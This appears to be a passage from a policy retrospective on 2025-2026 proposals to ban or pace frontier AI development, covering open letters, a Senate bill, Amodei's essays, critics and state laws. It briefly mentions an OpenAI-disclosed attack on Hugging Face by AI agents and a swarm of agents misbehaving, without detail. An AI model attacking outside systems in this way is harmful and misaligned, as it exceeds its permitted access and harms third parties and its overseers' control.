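In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

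Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories of the open letter calling for the ban. Religious leaders and five Nobel laureates also signed, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 71,000 people have signed the letter, over twice as many as signed the 2023 pause letter.

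Barnett had complained in 2023 that people campaigned for a pause without saying how it should end. The signatories did name two conditions for ending the ban, but they didn't say who would judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support was enough. Even specialists disagree so much about the risk that the ban could last a very long time.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would go further by permanently banning superintelligence, which they defined to include any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.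 Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

Someone who signed the 2025 statement might oppose the bill, because the signatories would lift the ban once their conditions were met. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, which would be hard to negotiate. In the US, regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027.

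AI company employees asked for much less in July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

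The employees reasoned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their request for the ability to slow AI is easy to support because it can appeal both to people who want to halt AI tomorrow and to people who hope never to slow it. It reflects the same concern for option value that led earlier longtermists to hold back from policy. But the letter left the hardest decisions for later, such as who would use the tools and what would make them do it.

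The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman, previously a leading supporter of faster progress, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

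Amodei thought a pause had made "little sense" in 2023, because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought one or two extra years would now be very valuable, because researchers could learn so much from current models. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave.

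If Amodei is right, the same policy can be bad in one year and good three years later, and early research could not have given a permanent answer. But Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. Amodei was also judging a pause that would have stopped his own company from training larger models.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the heads of several rival companies backed the essay, namely Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Amodei wanted relief from competition law so that companies could coordinate, much as Muehlhauser had suggested, but Altman thought they could start coordinating without it.

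Some critics objected to the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race encouraged recklessness but didn't want the industry to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may well benefit if everyone slows down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. This suspicion is an obstacle to the third step in particular.

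Amodei published a second part on 30 November, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles for legislation. Companies would assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would submit to outside tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and meet safety standards that depended on what the model could do. The newest idea was a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor. Anthropic said that it would try a 14-day version and that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

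Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked him to separate the two objections by saying whether he would want a pause if China and everyone else relevant joined it. Someone who doubts only that a pause is feasible should help work on a treaty, but someone who thinks a pause is undesirable should oppose even a perfect treaty. Karnofsky had taken the first position in 2023, and Belrose the second.

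Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collected other objections from people who wanted stronger measures. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thought nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell what a model might do later, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous companies a "stamp of approval". This is also a serious objection to audits, which are popular, because an auditor needs to know what a dangerous model looks like.

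Charlie Bullock's response shows more agreement. In April, he and Winter had advised governments not to overregulate AI in the short term and argued that some policies could reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, but he agreed with many of Amodei's proposals. He didn't believe that Anthropic would lobby for them, because the only federal bill it had supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei had described and see whether Anthropic backed it.

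### Where the agreement came from

The table compares the main requests with Muehlhauser's 2023 list.

| Request | On Muehlhauser's list? | Position in early December 2026 | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | No | Law in California | Whether disclosure changes what companies do |
| Incident reports | Yes | Law in California; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Which incidents count |
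| Independent audits | Yes | Illinois law takes effect in 2027 | Whether a failed audit has consequences |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes, through licences | Proposed by Amodei, and by Sanders and Casar | Whether regulators can recognize the danger |
| Exemption from competition law for safety work | Yes | Amodei wants one | Whether companies need to wait for it |
| Waiting period before a model improves its successor | No | Anthropic is trying 14 days | Whether even 90 days is enough |
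| Ban on superintelligence | No | Bill in committee | Whether a ban is possible or desirable |

Research produced many of the policy ideas that advocates could choose from. Muehlhauser said none of his ideas was original to him, and *AI policy ideas* shows that several other lists existed by 2023. Research also occasionally changed a position. For example, recent analyses turned Muehlhauser against subsidies for American chip factories. But the ideas existed for years before they had wide support, so research alone doesn't explain why people became more confident in them.

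New AI systems explain this better, at least for Amodei. He went from asking for disclosure to asking for binding tests after Mythos Preview, and then for a slower pace after the Hugging Face attack. His account may leave out commercial motives, but the dates fit it. Advocates didn't have to wait to learn from these events, because people who had campaigned since 2023 saw them too. Waiting would have helped if acting earlier had tied advocates to a bad law, but so far California's disclosure law hasn't stopped anyone from asking for more.

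Attempts to legislate supplied many of the details. Anthropic's June framework would cover some companies based on a threshold of $500 million in AI revenue and give developers 15 days to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 had already used both numbers. Their reuse may mean that legislators chose well, or only that familiar numbers are easier to defend.

Legislation also gave advocates an example of how companies respond to a rule, which a think tank could otherwise only have predicted. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own scaling policy, and he worries that companies could publish the required risk assessments without changing how they work.

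In September 2026, less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on advanced AI wrote to the AI companies. They thought coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).
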